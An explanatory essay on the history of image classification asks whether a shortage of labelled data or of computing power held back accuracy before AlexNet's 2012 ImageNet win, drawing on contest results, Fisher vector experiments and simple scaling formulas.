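# Labelled data or computing power: which held back image recognition before deep learning?

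## The 2012 change in image recognition and the two explanations for it

Image classification means choosing, from a fixed list, the name of the main object in a photograph. A program learns to do this from images that people have already sorted into the right categories, and researchers then measure how often it classifies new photographs correctly. Until 2012, the most accurate programs relied on ways of describing an image that researchers had designed by hand. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the field's largest contest, and it made about two-fifths fewer errors than the runner-up. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units, with many layers in a deep network, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units.

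Networks of this type and the method of training them dated from the 1980s. Two of the inputs were much newer: ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, and the graphics processor, a chip built for video games that scientists had recently learned to program for other work. The two common explanations of the change are therefore that neural networks had lacked enough labelled data or that they had lacked enough computing power.

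### ImageNet and its yearly contest

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) described the first version of the collection, which Fei-Fei Li's group built at Princeton. The group took its categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into sets of synonyms, each standing for one concept. They planned to illustrate most of WordNet's 80,000 noun concepts with 500 to 1,000 photographs each, or about 50 million in all. The first version held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By August 2014, the collection had grown to 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

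Finding photographs was easier than checking them. The group sent each category's name and synonyms to several image search engines, repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and collected more than 10,000 candidates per category. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them. The group hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read a definition of the category and marked the images that fitted it. Several workers voted on each image, and harder categories needed more votes. For example, "Burmese cat" might need five votes per image and "cat" fewer. Deng and colleagues had independent checkers review a sample of categories, and 99.7% of the labels were right.

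This checking made labelling images laborious. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a talk marking the contest's end, gives their early estimate of the work. They assumed 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images in each, three checks per image and two images a second, which comes to 600 million seconds, or 19 years for one person working without a break. In the end, 49,000 workers from 167 countries did the job between 2007 and 2010. The talk puts the earlier collections at 9,000 images (Caltech 101), 30,000 (PASCAL VOC), 37,000 (LabelMe) and 131,000 (SUN).

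The contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge or ILSVRC, ran from 2010 to 2017 on a subset of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Each image carries a single label, which creates a difficulty for scoring. A photograph with the label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program that answers "apple" has made no real mistake. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. If Cᵢ is the true label of test image i, cᵢⱼ is the program's j-th guess, and d is 0 when the two match and 1 when they differ, then over N test images

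top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ).

Top-5 accuracy is 100% minus the top-5 error. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the program's top-ranked guess is wrong. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

### How a Fisher vector system works

The strongest hand-designed systems of the time described an image by its Fisher vector, a long list of numbers that records how the image's small patches differ from typical patches. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues describe the procedure in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*. The program shrinks the photograph to at most 100,000 pixels and cuts out overlapping squares, 24 pixels on a side, at five scales, producing about 10,000 patches. A fixed formula turns each patch into a list of numbers describing its edges or its colours, and a standard statistical method compresses that list to 64 numbers.

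The encoding step compares these patches with a model of patches in general. The researchers have fitted this model beforehand to about a million patches from many images. It treats the population of patches as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, typically 256 of them, and cluster k has a weight wₖ, a centre μₖ and a spread σₖ. For an image with patches x₁ to x_T, the program computes for every cluster

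(1 / (T√wₖ)) Σₜ γₜ(k) (xₜ − μₖ) / σₖ,

where γₜ(k) is the probability that patch t belongs to cluster k. The sum gives the average direction in which this image's patches depart from the cluster's centre, and a second sum of the same sort covers departures from its spread. Two sums, 64 numbers per patch and 256 clusters make 32,768 numbers. Joining a vector for edges to a vector for colours doubles that to about 65,000.

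The system uses labels only at the last step, when training on labelled images sets the weights of a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products to get a score for each category, and ranks the categories by score. Extra labelled images can therefore improve the weights, but they don't change the method the designers chose for describing an image.

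The method also placed heavy demands on computers. Uncompressed, the 65,000-number vectors for the contest's training images take up about 310 gigabytes. That was more than the memory of the servers that Sánchez and colleagues used, and they devoted much of their work to compressing the vectors.

### How AlexNet works

AlexNet works from an image's raw colour values instead of the hand-designed description. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes how the network passes the values of a 224-by-224-pixel image through eight layers. The first five are convolutional, so each one slides a set of small filters over its input and records how strongly every filter responds at every position. In the last three, each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer, and the final layer outputs 1,000 probabilities, one per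 category.

Almost all of the network's 60 million parameters started at random values. The program worked through the training images in batches of 128. For each batch, it used backpropagation, a procedure popularised in the 1980s, to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusted every parameter slightly to reduce it. After about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images, the filters of the first layer responded to edges at particular angles and to blobs of colour. An engineer might well have designed such filters by hand, but training produced them, and everything in the later layers, from the labelled examples.

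AlexNet therefore depends on labels far more than a Fisher vector system does, and it had barely enough of them. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits to set 60 million parameters. A network with so few labels for its size tends to overfit, meaning it memorises its training images and does poorly on new ones. To counter this, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, with small shifts in the colour of the light. The crops and reflections alone multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very alike. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step.

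Computing power was also limited. Training the network took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, and its designers split it across both cards because it did not fit on one. They wrote that its size was limited mainly by memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and that both faster processors and bigger datasets would improve the results.

### The results

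Russakovsky and colleagues give the size of the training set and the winning score for each of the first five contests. The errors below are for entries that used only the contest's training images.

| Year | Training images | Best top-5 error | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,261,406 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features, linear classifier |
| 2011 | 1,229,413 | 25.8% | Fisher vectors, linear classifier |
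| 2012 | 1,281,167 | 16.4% | AlexNet |
| 2013 | 1,281,167 | 11.7% | Convolutional networks |
| 2014 | 1,281,167 | 6.7% | Convolutional networks |

The 2012 result is usually given as an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team with a Fisher vector system. That comparison slightly overstates AlexNet's advantage. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reached 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which they had first trained on the whole of ImageNet, which then held 15 million images. Without the extra images, an average of five networks had an error rate of 16.4%, and a single network 18.2%. The runner-up had also averaged several classifiers, so 16.4% against 26.2% is the fairer comparison, with a gap of almost ten points.

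AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the 2012 jump equalled three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on whether one tracks the error, its logarithm or its reciprocal. That earlier rate is little more than a guess, because it is based on only two contests. The organisers also changed some of the categories between 2010 and 2012, which makes comparisons across those years even rougher.

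The 2010 contest data allow a cleaner comparison, because both kinds of system have published results on them. Sánchez and colleagues report 74.5% top-5 accuracy for the best Fisher vector system and 83.0% for AlexNet. Both were trained on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, so a difference in the number of labels cannot explain the 8.5-point gap. Some of the gap may exist because the Toronto group enlarged its training set with crops and altered lighting, which Sánchez and colleagues note they did not do. A larger limitation is that the comparison covers only one dataset size, so it does not show whether AlexNet would also have been ahead with 100,000 images or 10,000.

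The table shows that the training set hardly changed in size over five years. The winning error stayed above 25% for two contests even though the labels were available, then fell by more than half after 2012 on an identical set of training images. Labels were clearly not sufficient, and better methods and hardware could get much more out of the same ones, but the labels may still have been necessary.

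### What the participants said afterwards

About four years after the contest, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton added a prologue and an epilogue to a reprint of their paper. In the prologue, they write that deep networks disappointed in the 1980s because "they needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". In the epilogue, they give much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks but call Li's labelled dataset the "essential missing ingredient". An epilogue is a natural place to thank people, so it would be unwise to read the phrase as a measurement. But it is striking that researchers so closely associated with training on graphics processors singled out the data.

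Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who had been one of the sceptics, credited both large datasets and large-scale computation, along with some technical innovations. He thought that earlier collections such as Caltech 101 and PASCAL VOC had too few training images, and that the field regarded the small datasets on which neural networks did well as toys. He also recalled telling Hinton that vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the real-world datasets they used.

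That recollection complicates the data explanation, because in it ImageNet was also a test that sceptics would accept. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history that Hinton reviewed, describes a precedent. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and others in Switzerland had trained on graphics processors, won four image recognition contests on smaller datasets, but the field carried on as before. The smaller datasets may have limited the network's accuracy, or it may already have been the better method when few people were paying attention. Only in the first case would a shortage of labelled data have held back accuracy.

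Li had not built ImageNet with neural networks in mind. Li and Deng describe it as a response to a problem of generalisation. A model too simple for the visual world fits it badly, and a model flexible enough for it overfits when examples are few. Most of the field was working on better models, but Li wanted to shift the effort to data. Their talk lists the later success of neural networks under "unexpected outcomes". According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", and many people doubted that the algorithms of the day could make use of so many images. For two years the contest results seemed to support these doubts, and Li began to wonder whether the project had failed. In 2024, Li described 2012 as the moment when neural networks, big data and graphics processors came together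 for the first time.

Hsu similarly concludes that each of these elements depended on the others. This is probably right, but it does not show how much each one mattered. If labels and computing power were both indispensable, removing either would have eliminated AlexNet's lead, so the whole lead could be attributed to either one. It also does not identify the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would have improved accuracy the most for the effort required. Identifying it would require knowing how much the lead shrinks with a tenth of the labels, how much it shrinks with a tenth of the computation, and which shortage was harder to overcome before 2012.

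## What it means for data or compute to be the binding constraint

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, formalised the problem several years before AlexNet. It considers a researcher with a limited number of examples and limited computing time, who must choose how flexible a model to use, how many of the examples to train on and how precisely to fit the model to them. The resulting error has three parts. Approximation error arises because even the best model of the chosen type is imperfect, estimation error because the examples are only a sample, and optimisation error because training stops before it reaches the best fit. The researcher tries to minimise the total error within both limits.

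Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem small-scale if it is limited by the number of examples, and large-scale if it is limited by computing time. The terms don't refer to absolute size, so a million images are a small-scale problem for someone with enough computers.

### Error as a sum of two terms

A simpler formula keeps only the two inputs in dispute:

error ≈ A/Cᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

C is training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, and D is the number of labelled images. A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The first term is the error that more compute would remove, and the second is the error that more labels would remove.

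Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, derive this form as an approximation of the model they fit to published ImageNet results. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, tested a similar form that uses network size instead of compute. They trained a convolutional network at different sizes on subsets of the contest's images, the smallest containing one image in 64. Increasing only the number of images or only the network size helped at first, then stopped helping at a level that depended on the other. Using only runs with at most an eighth of the images and a sixteenth of the parameters, they predicted the error of larger runs with an average relative error below 5%.

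If effort is measured in money, the formula shows which constraint is binding. Suppose a laboratory has spent K_C on compute and K_D on labels, at constant prices. An extra dollar of compute then reduces the error by about a(A/Cᵃ)/K_C, and an extra dollar of labels by about b(B/Dᵇ)/K_D. The input with the larger reduction is the binding constraint. A large compute term and a low price of compute are therefore both reasons to buy more compute.

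How scarce a resource is also depends on who needs it and when. Before 2009, anyone who wanted a million labelled photographs had to organise the labelling. By 2012, researchers could get them from ImageNet. So labels may have been very scarce for the field in 2006 but available to a single laboratory with almost no effort in 2012.

### A worked example

Suppose that a and b are both one half, so that quadrupling an input halves its term. Most of the theoretical results that *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reviews have exponents of one half or one, though real image classifiers improve much more slowly. In an invented example, a laboratory has a fixed set of labelled images. Its shortage of labels adds 10 percentage points to the error, and its shortage of compute initially adds 40.

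| Compute (start = 1) | Compute term | Label term | Total error | Saved by 4 × compute | Saved by 4 × labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| 16 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 64 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 2.5 | 5 |

If quadrupling either input costs the same, compute is the binding constraint until it has grown 16-fold, and labels are binding after that, even though the labels themselves haven't changed. If quadrupling the labels costs ten times as much as quadrupling the compute, compute is still binding in the last row, because more compute adds 2.5 points for one unit of money, while more labels add 5 points for ten.

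When the error is a sum of terms, more of either input always helps a little. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) derives a different rule from a theoretical model in which a system learns common patterns before rare ones. Under this rule, the error is roughly the largest of the separate terms, so the error in the first row would be 40, and quadrupling the labels would not reduce it. More of one input can then be useless until there is enough of another, which would fit the first two years of the ImageNet contest, when plentiful labels brought only modest progress. However, the rule is an approximation for very large systems, and a real system probably gains from both inputs when the terms are nearly equal.

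### Why the answer depends on the method

The constants differ from one method to another. Erdil and Besiroglu allow A and B to shrink from year to year as methods improve. Which method is better may also depend on scale. They cite a test in which a miniature Vision Transformer, a more recent type of network, performed badly when it had only as much compute as a convolutional network from 1989.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argue from statistical theory in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that a model with few parameters eventually stops improving, however much data or compute it gets, because it lacks some of the features that matter. A model with many parameters, such as a deep network, can go on improving, but it may do worse than the simple one when data or compute is scarce. A Fisher vector system is shallow and has many numbers in its encoding, but the encoding is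 fixed, so it should also stop improving eventually.

Two more invented formulas illustrate this. Suppose compute is ample and D is the number of images in millions. The shallow system's error is 20 + 5/√D, where 20 is the floor, and the deep system's error is 15/√D.

| Labelled images | Shallow error | Deep error | Lead of the deep system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,500 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| 250,000 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
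| 1,000,000 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 4,000,000 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

At a million images, 20 of the shallow system's 25 points of error come from its encoding, and no number of labels would remove them. Its designers could reasonably say that they needed better features more than data. The deep system's error comes entirely from a shortage of labels. Two groups with the same dataset could therefore disagree about whether labels were scarce, and each could be right about its own system.

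Such formulas fail outside a certain range. With 10,000 images, the formula for the deep system gives an error of 150%, which is impossible. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, list this among the faults of the usual sum, since the error should level off at that of a system that has learned nothing. They also point out that the sum cannot represent overfitting. Their own formula includes a term for it that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of distinct examples. In one experiment, they trained simple networks on between 10 and 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Even with all 60,000, networks with more than about 250,000 parameters did worse than smaller ones.

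### Four meanings of "it was the data"

People who credit ImageNet with the 2012 result may be making any of four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The most modest claim about data is that more labels raised accuracy for every method. To test this, researchers can train each system on larger and larger subsets of the same images and plot its accuracy against the number of images. The claim is supported if accuracy rises for every method, and false if some method does no better with a million images than with a hundred thousand. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't explain why one method beat another.

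A more interesting claim is that deep networks gain more accuracy from extra labels than shallow systems do. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the value of the labels depends on the method. Its size is the deep system's gain minus the shallow system's. In the invented table, going from 250,000 to a million images cuts the deep system's error by 15 points and the shallow system's by 5, so the interaction is 10 points. The claim is supported if the deep system's lead grows with the dataset, while a constant or shrinking lead refutes it.

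Whether there is an interaction depends on whether errors are compared as ratios or in percentage points. If one system's error falls from 40% to 20% and the other's from 20% to 10%, both have halved, so there is no interaction in ratios. But the lead has shrunk from 20 points to 10, which is an interaction in favour of the weaker system. Points are the natural choice for working out how much of AlexNet's lead was a data effect, because the lead is usually given in points.

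The claim may also be that deep networks lose to shallow systems below some number of labels. This is a stronger claim than an interaction, because a deep network's lead can shrink on smaller datasets without disappearing. Researchers can test for such a threshold directly by training both kinds of system from scratch on, say, 10,000 images. If the shallow system wins, the threshold lies above that size. If the deep network wins at every size tested, there is no threshold in that range.

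Such a test is easy to get wrong, because a network with AlexNet's 60 million parameters may overfit badly on 10,000 images where a smaller network would do well, as the experiment with handwritten digits suggests. If AlexNet lost, that would then establish a threshold for AlexNet, but perhaps not for deep networks in general. DanNet's wins on smaller datasets in 2011 are already evidence against a single threshold for all tasks.

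Finally, the claim may concern the field's attention. ImageNet gave researchers a shared benchmark, a common test for comparing methods, which made the winner visible. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the ImageNet contest as a "striking showcase" for deep learning. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says he thinks that deep learning carried a stigma and that the field might have taken many more years to accept it without benchmarks such as ImageNet. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), mainstream researchers had regarded deep networks as impractical to compute and short on theoretical elegance.

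The best evidence for this social effect would be a deep network that was already more accurate than other methods before 2012 but that the field ignored until the contest. Evidence that deep networks were less accurate on the earlier datasets would count against it, because researchers would then have had good reason to prefer other methods. The social effect can explain when people adopted deep learning, but it cannot explain any of AlexNet's lead on the test images.

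The benchmark's role as a public contest is hard to separate entirely from the interaction between data and compute. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports their view that several rival methods faded around 2014 partly because benchmarks suited systems that improve reliably with scale. If they are right, a contest with 1.2 million training images was both a prominent and a favourable place for a deep network to compete.

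### Why more images also mean more computation

All these tests require researchers to vary labels and compute separately, which is harder than the formula makes it look. A network processes every training image many times, so a larger dataset automatically means more work. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the usual approximation:

training compute = 3 × operations per forward pass × passes over the data × number of images.

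A forward pass is the calculation that turns one image into a prediction. Backpropagation then requires two calculations at each layer, one for the layer's parameters and one for its input, and each takes about as many operations as the forward pass through that layer. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and the two together take about three times as many. Epoch AI calls the formula a heuristic, since the exact ratio depends on the network and how it is trained.

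AlexNet needs about 1.4 billion operations for a forward pass, and its training took about 90 passes through 1.28 million images. The total is 3 × 1.4 billion × 90 × 1.28 million, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, close to the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ that Erdil and Besiroglu use. With only 10,000 images, the same network and number of passes would have required about 3.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than 1% as many. The Toronto group would have finished training in about an hour instead of five to six days, and a machine twenty times slower would have finished within a day. A laboratory with only 10,000 labelled images would therefore have had little use for a faster processor, at least for a network of this size.

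An experimenter who cuts the dataset from 1.28 million images to 10,000 therefore has two options. One is to keep the 90 passes, which also cuts compute by a factor of 128, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to the shorter training. The other is to keep compute the same by showing the network each image about 11,500 times.

These repeats are poor substitutes for new images. Bryant and Liu count distinct examples separately from examples seen, because further training cannot remove the part of the error that comes from overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in language models, repetition beyond a certain point makes results worse. This suggests checking whether the network trained on 10,000 images keeps improving with more passes. If it stops improving, it is short of labels, and the experimenter can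 ignore the lost compute. If it is still improving, the experiment has mixed the effects of labels and compute.

A shortage of compute can also look like a shortage of data. Bottou and Bousquet treat the number of training examples as a choice, because a researcher with too little computing time may do best to leave some out. Thompson and colleagues report that deep networks were still so slow in 2009 that researchers had to use smaller models or fewer training examples. So a small training set in a paper from those years is weak evidence that no larger one existed.

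The link between data and compute is stronger if networks grow along with their datasets. Thompson and colleagues argue that a deep network needs more parameters as the number of examples rises, and that the compute needed for training scales with the product of the two. Ten times as many images would then require about a hundred times as much compute. ImageNet created a need for computing power that earlier datasets had not, so part of the apparent effect of compute in 2012 may depend on ImageNet.

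### The equal-data argument

Both methods had the same images in 2012, so the general effect of extra labels cannot explain the gap between them. If those labels had removed the same number of points from both systems' errors, AlexNet's lead would have been the same size with or without ImageNet.

The 2012 comparison holds the number of images fixed, so it cannot rule out the interaction or the threshold, which both concern how the lead changes with that number. Two varieties of wheat can receive the same fertiliser and differ in yield only because one makes better use of it. In the invented table, the deep system leads by 10 points at a million images and has no lead at 250,000, so the whole lead is a data effect even though both systems always train on identical images. If the deep system's error were instead 10 + 5/√D, the errors at a million images would still be 25% and 15%, but the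 lead would be 10 points at every size and none of it would be a data effect. A comparison at a million images alone therefore cannot show whether the lead is a data effect.

The argument also gives little support to the compute explanation. The two systems differed both in how they described images and in how many operations they used, so the gap at equal data could come from the method, the compute or both.

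*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* compares two networks trained on different amounts of data. A single network pretrained on the whole of ImageNet had a top-5 error of 16.6% in the contest, compared with 18.2% for one without the extra images. A shortage of labelled images was therefore probably still limiting the deep network at 1.2 million, though the pretrained network also had an additional layer. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report no Fisher vector system trained with the same extra images, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benefit of more labels depends on the method.

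The other result comes from an older version of ImageNet with 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories, half of them for training. There the network had a top-5 error of 40.9%, and the best published alternative 60.9%. This 20-point lead was more than twice the 8.7-point lead calculated from the same paper's figures for the 2010 contest data, and the training set was more than three times as large. The network may have gained more from the extra data than the alternative did. But the task was also harder, with more categories and only about 440 training images in each, instead of about 1,260. The wider lead could also be due to the larger number of categories or to the higher error rates, which leave more room for a difference. A cleaner test would keep the 1,000 categories and train both kinds of system on the same subsets at several sizes.

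## How shallow encodings respond to more labelled images

In 2011, the group at the Xerox Research Centre Europe that developed the Fisher vector, a shallow encoding, tested it on about a million photographs. Whether its accuracy kept improving with more labelled images depended on the length of the encoding. AlexNet's rivals relied on shallow encodings like this one. If their accuracy had already levelled off at, say, 50,000 images, ImageNet's million could have helped only the neural networks, which would be one explanation of AlexNet's lead.

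### Longer encodings gained more from extra images

The designers of a Fisher vector system choose how long the vector is. Its length is

2 × D × N × R,

where D is the number of values that describe each patch, N is the number of bell-shaped clusters, or Gaussians, in the model of typical patches, and R is the number of regions into which the designers divide the image. With 64 values per patch and a single region, 16 Gaussians give 2,048 numbers and 256 Gaussians give 32,768. A longer vector gives the linear classifier more weights to learn and so more capacity, the ability to represent complex patterns.

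*High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, by Sánchez and Perronnin, compared five encoding lengths on growing sets of images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Flickr members post photographs to groups on subjects such as cars or horses, and the researchers used each group's subject as the label for its images. They collected 926,000 images for 18 of the 20 categories in PASCAL VOC, an older image recognition contest, and tested the classifiers on PASCAL's own images. They scored the results by mean average precision, which measures how well a system ranks images that contain an object above those that don't, averaged over the categories. It runs from 0 to 100% and is not comparable with top-5 accuracy.

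| Training images | 16 Gaussians | 256 Gaussians | Advantage of the longer encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 35.1% | 39.9% | 4.8 points |
| 45,000 | 43.9% | 50.4% | 6.5 points |
| 926,000 | 44.5% | 55.7% | 11.2 points |

Between 1,800 and 45,000 images, the short encoding gained about 1.9 points per doubling of the training set, and the long one gained about 2.3. Between 45,000 and 926,000 images, the training set doubled about 4.4 times. The short encoding gained 0.6 points over that range, or 0.14 per doubling, and the long one gained 5.3 points, or 1.2 per doubling. The short encoding therefore barely improved after the first 45,000 images, while the long one kept improving at about half its earlier rate.

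Extra labels thus helped more when the system had more capacity. This kind of interaction could explain AlexNet's lead, although the comparison included no neural network. The interaction appears in ratios as well as in points. The short encoding's gap to a perfect score was 8% larger than the long encoding's at 1,800 images and 25% larger at 926,000.

The figure of 1.2 points per doubling may be too low for the long encoding, because it averages in categories that received hardly any new images. Sánchez and Perronnin capped each category at 2,500 images to get the set of 45,000, then removed the cap for the largest set. This raised the number of car images to 136,000, but the number of dining table images only to 2,800.

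Sánchez and Perronnin also varied the number of ImageNet categories. Lengthening the encoding from 2,048 to 32,768 numbers raised top-5 accuracy from 97.5% to 98.2% with 10 categories, and from 32.7% to 46.2% with all 1,000. They count this as further evidence that large training sets need long encodings, but it is weaker evidence than the Flickr curves because adding categories also makes the task harder. With 10 categories, five random guesses would include the right one half the time, so there is little room for one method to outperform another.

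### The memory limit

Longer encodings were the obvious next step, but they take a lot of storage. The longest vectors that Sánchez and Perronnin used had about 524,000 numbers. At four bytes per number, that came to 2 megabytes per image, 2.8 terabytes for the contest's images and about 23 terabytes for the whole of ImageNet. Winners of the 2009 PASCAL contest had used vectors of up to 2 million numbers, but for a much smaller collection.

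Storage on this scale also made training slow. When the researchers tried to train on uncompressed vectors of 262,144 numbers, their machine spent most of its time reading from disk and kept only one of its 16 processing units busy on average, so they could not finish training in a reasonable time.

The simpler of their two ways around the problem was to shorten each vector by adding together numbers from different positions. Shortening the vectors to an eighth of their length cut the score on PASCAL's 2007 images from 58.3% to 55.2%. A Fisher vector built at that shorter length from the start scored 55.3%, so there was no benefit in computing the long one first. The extra numbers evidently carried information that a shorter vector could not hold.

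The more successful way, product quantisation, keeps the full length but stores each number less precisely. The program cuts the vector into groups of eight numbers and replaces each group with the closest match from a list of 256 typical groups. A position in that list takes one byte, whereas the eight original numbers take 32. The program also skips about half of the Gaussians, those to which none of the image's patches belong, so the stored vector is about 64 times smaller in total. During training, it unpacks one image's vector at a time. The score on the PASCAL images fell only from 58.3% to 57.3%.

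Compression let the contest's training set fit into the machine's memory and all 16 processing units work at once. The best top-5 accuracy without compression had been 46.2%. With compression, an encoding eight times as long reached 56.1%. The researchers then doubled the length again, took ten times as many patches from each image and trained for longer, which raised accuracy to 67.9%. Adding colour raised it to 74.3%. The number of labelled images stayed the same throughout.

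Length accounts for only part of that improvement. In their later article, Sánchez and colleagues report a top-5 accuracy of 64.2% with 16 Gaussians for edges and 16 for colour, or about 4,000 numbers. A short encoding could therefore do much better than the 16-Gaussian one in the 2011 experiments, and a better-tuned one might have gained more from the Flickr images. The later article also gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of length. With the same patches, training method and compression, lengthening the encoding from about 4,000 to 65,000 numbers raised top-5 accuracy from 62.1% to 72.0%.

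The shortage of memory was a hardware constraint that kept shallow systems from making full use of the labels researchers already had. However, by 2011, a year before AlexNet, a better algorithm had overcome much of it on the same machines, so the shortage cannot account for all of the gap in 2012.

### Loosely labelled photographs from Flickr

The Xerox group had already shown in 2010 that a Fisher vector system could gain from a much larger training set. *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification*, a set of slides by Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink on their contest entries, describes three versions of the system for that year's PASCAL contest. The version trained on the contest's own images, about 10,000 of them, scored 61.2%. The version trained on about a million Flickr images scored 65.5%, and a combination of the two scored 68.3%. Nobody had checked the Flickr labels,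 so the extra data took no labelling effort.

The 65.5% is not strictly comparable with the other two scores because it is an average over 18 categories, as the Flickr collection had no sofas or television monitors. The combined system covered all 20 categories, and its gain of 7.1 points is evidence that shallow encodings could use large datasets. But that gain took about a hundred times as many images, or between six and seven doublings, so the score again rose by only a little over one point per doubling.

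With the contest images alone, the Xerox system came ninth, and the winning team scored 73.8% on the same data. A hundredfold increase in images closed a little over half of the gap to the winning team's better method, which used none of the extra images.

The Flickr results may also understate the value of carefully labelled images. Sánchez and Perronnin scored 55.7% on PASCAL's 2007 test with 926,000 Flickr images and an encoding of 32,768 numbers. They scored 55.3% with an encoding of the same length and only PASCAL's 5,000 training images. The two scores are averages over slightly different categories, but on this test it took nearly 200 Flickr images to match one PASCAL image. PASCAL's labels were more reliable, and its training photographs came from the same collection as its test photographs. Some of the flattening in the Flickr curves may therefore be due to wrong labels and unsuitable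 photographs, which more images of the same kind would not have fixed.

Fisher vectors improved much faster on smaller, more carefully labelled collections. Sánchez and colleagues report top-1 accuracy on Caltech 256, which has photographs in 256 categories, and on SUN 397, which has 397 categories of scenes.

| Collection | Training images per category | Top-1 accuracy | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
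| Caltech 256 | 15 | 41.0% | |
| Caltech 256 | 30 | 49.4% | 8.4 points |
| Caltech 256 | 60 | 57.3% | 7.9 points |
| SUN 397 | 5 | 21.1% | |
| SUN 397 | 10 | 29.1% | 8.0 points |
| SUN 397 | 20 | 37.4% | 8.3 points |
| SUN 397 | 50 | 47.2% | 7.4 points |

The curves show little sign of levelling off in either collection, but neither training set exceeded 20,000 images. Most methods improve quickly at that size, so the curves don't show what happens at a million. They do show that shallow encodings needed more than a handful of examples per category.

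Even the older, simpler bag-of-visual-words encoding benefited from more labelled images. It counts how many of an image's patches fall into each cluster and ignores how they differ from the cluster's centre. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Good Practice in Large-Scale Learning for Image Classification*, used it to tell apart closely related kinds of fungus, hoofed animal and vehicle. Going from 10 to 25 training images per category gave a relative increase in accuracy of 43% to 48% in all three groups, though accuracy remained below 15%.

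How much an encoding gained from more labelled images depended on what it recorded about the patches as well as on its length. Sánchez and colleagues compared Fisher vectors with bag-of-visual-words encodings of about the same length, roughly 130,000 numbers, on Caltech 256 and SUN 397. The Fisher vectors were more accurate on both datasets, and on SUN 397 in particular their lead widened as the number of training images grew.

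### Results on 10,000 categories

A still larger test used the older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories and about 4.5 million training images. Five top-1 accuracies on this dataset follow.

| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Average taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of visual words (2010) | 6.4% | Categories |
| Fisher vector, edges only (2011) | 16.7% | Categories |
| Fisher vector, edges only, better training | 19.1% | Categories |
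| Fisher vector, edges and colour | 21.9% | Categories |
| Convolutional network (2012) | 32.6% | Images |

Jia Deng and others obtained the 6.4%, and Sánchez and Perronnin the 16.7%, using an encoding of 131,000 numbers. Akata and colleagues raised this to 19.1%, mainly by tuning the classifier's training. They trained a separate classifier for each category to distinguish its images from all the others, and found that the ratio of non-matching to matching images had a large effect on accuracy. Sánchez and colleagues reached 21.9% by also using colour. Shallow methods more than tripled their accuracy on the same collection in about three years, without more labels.

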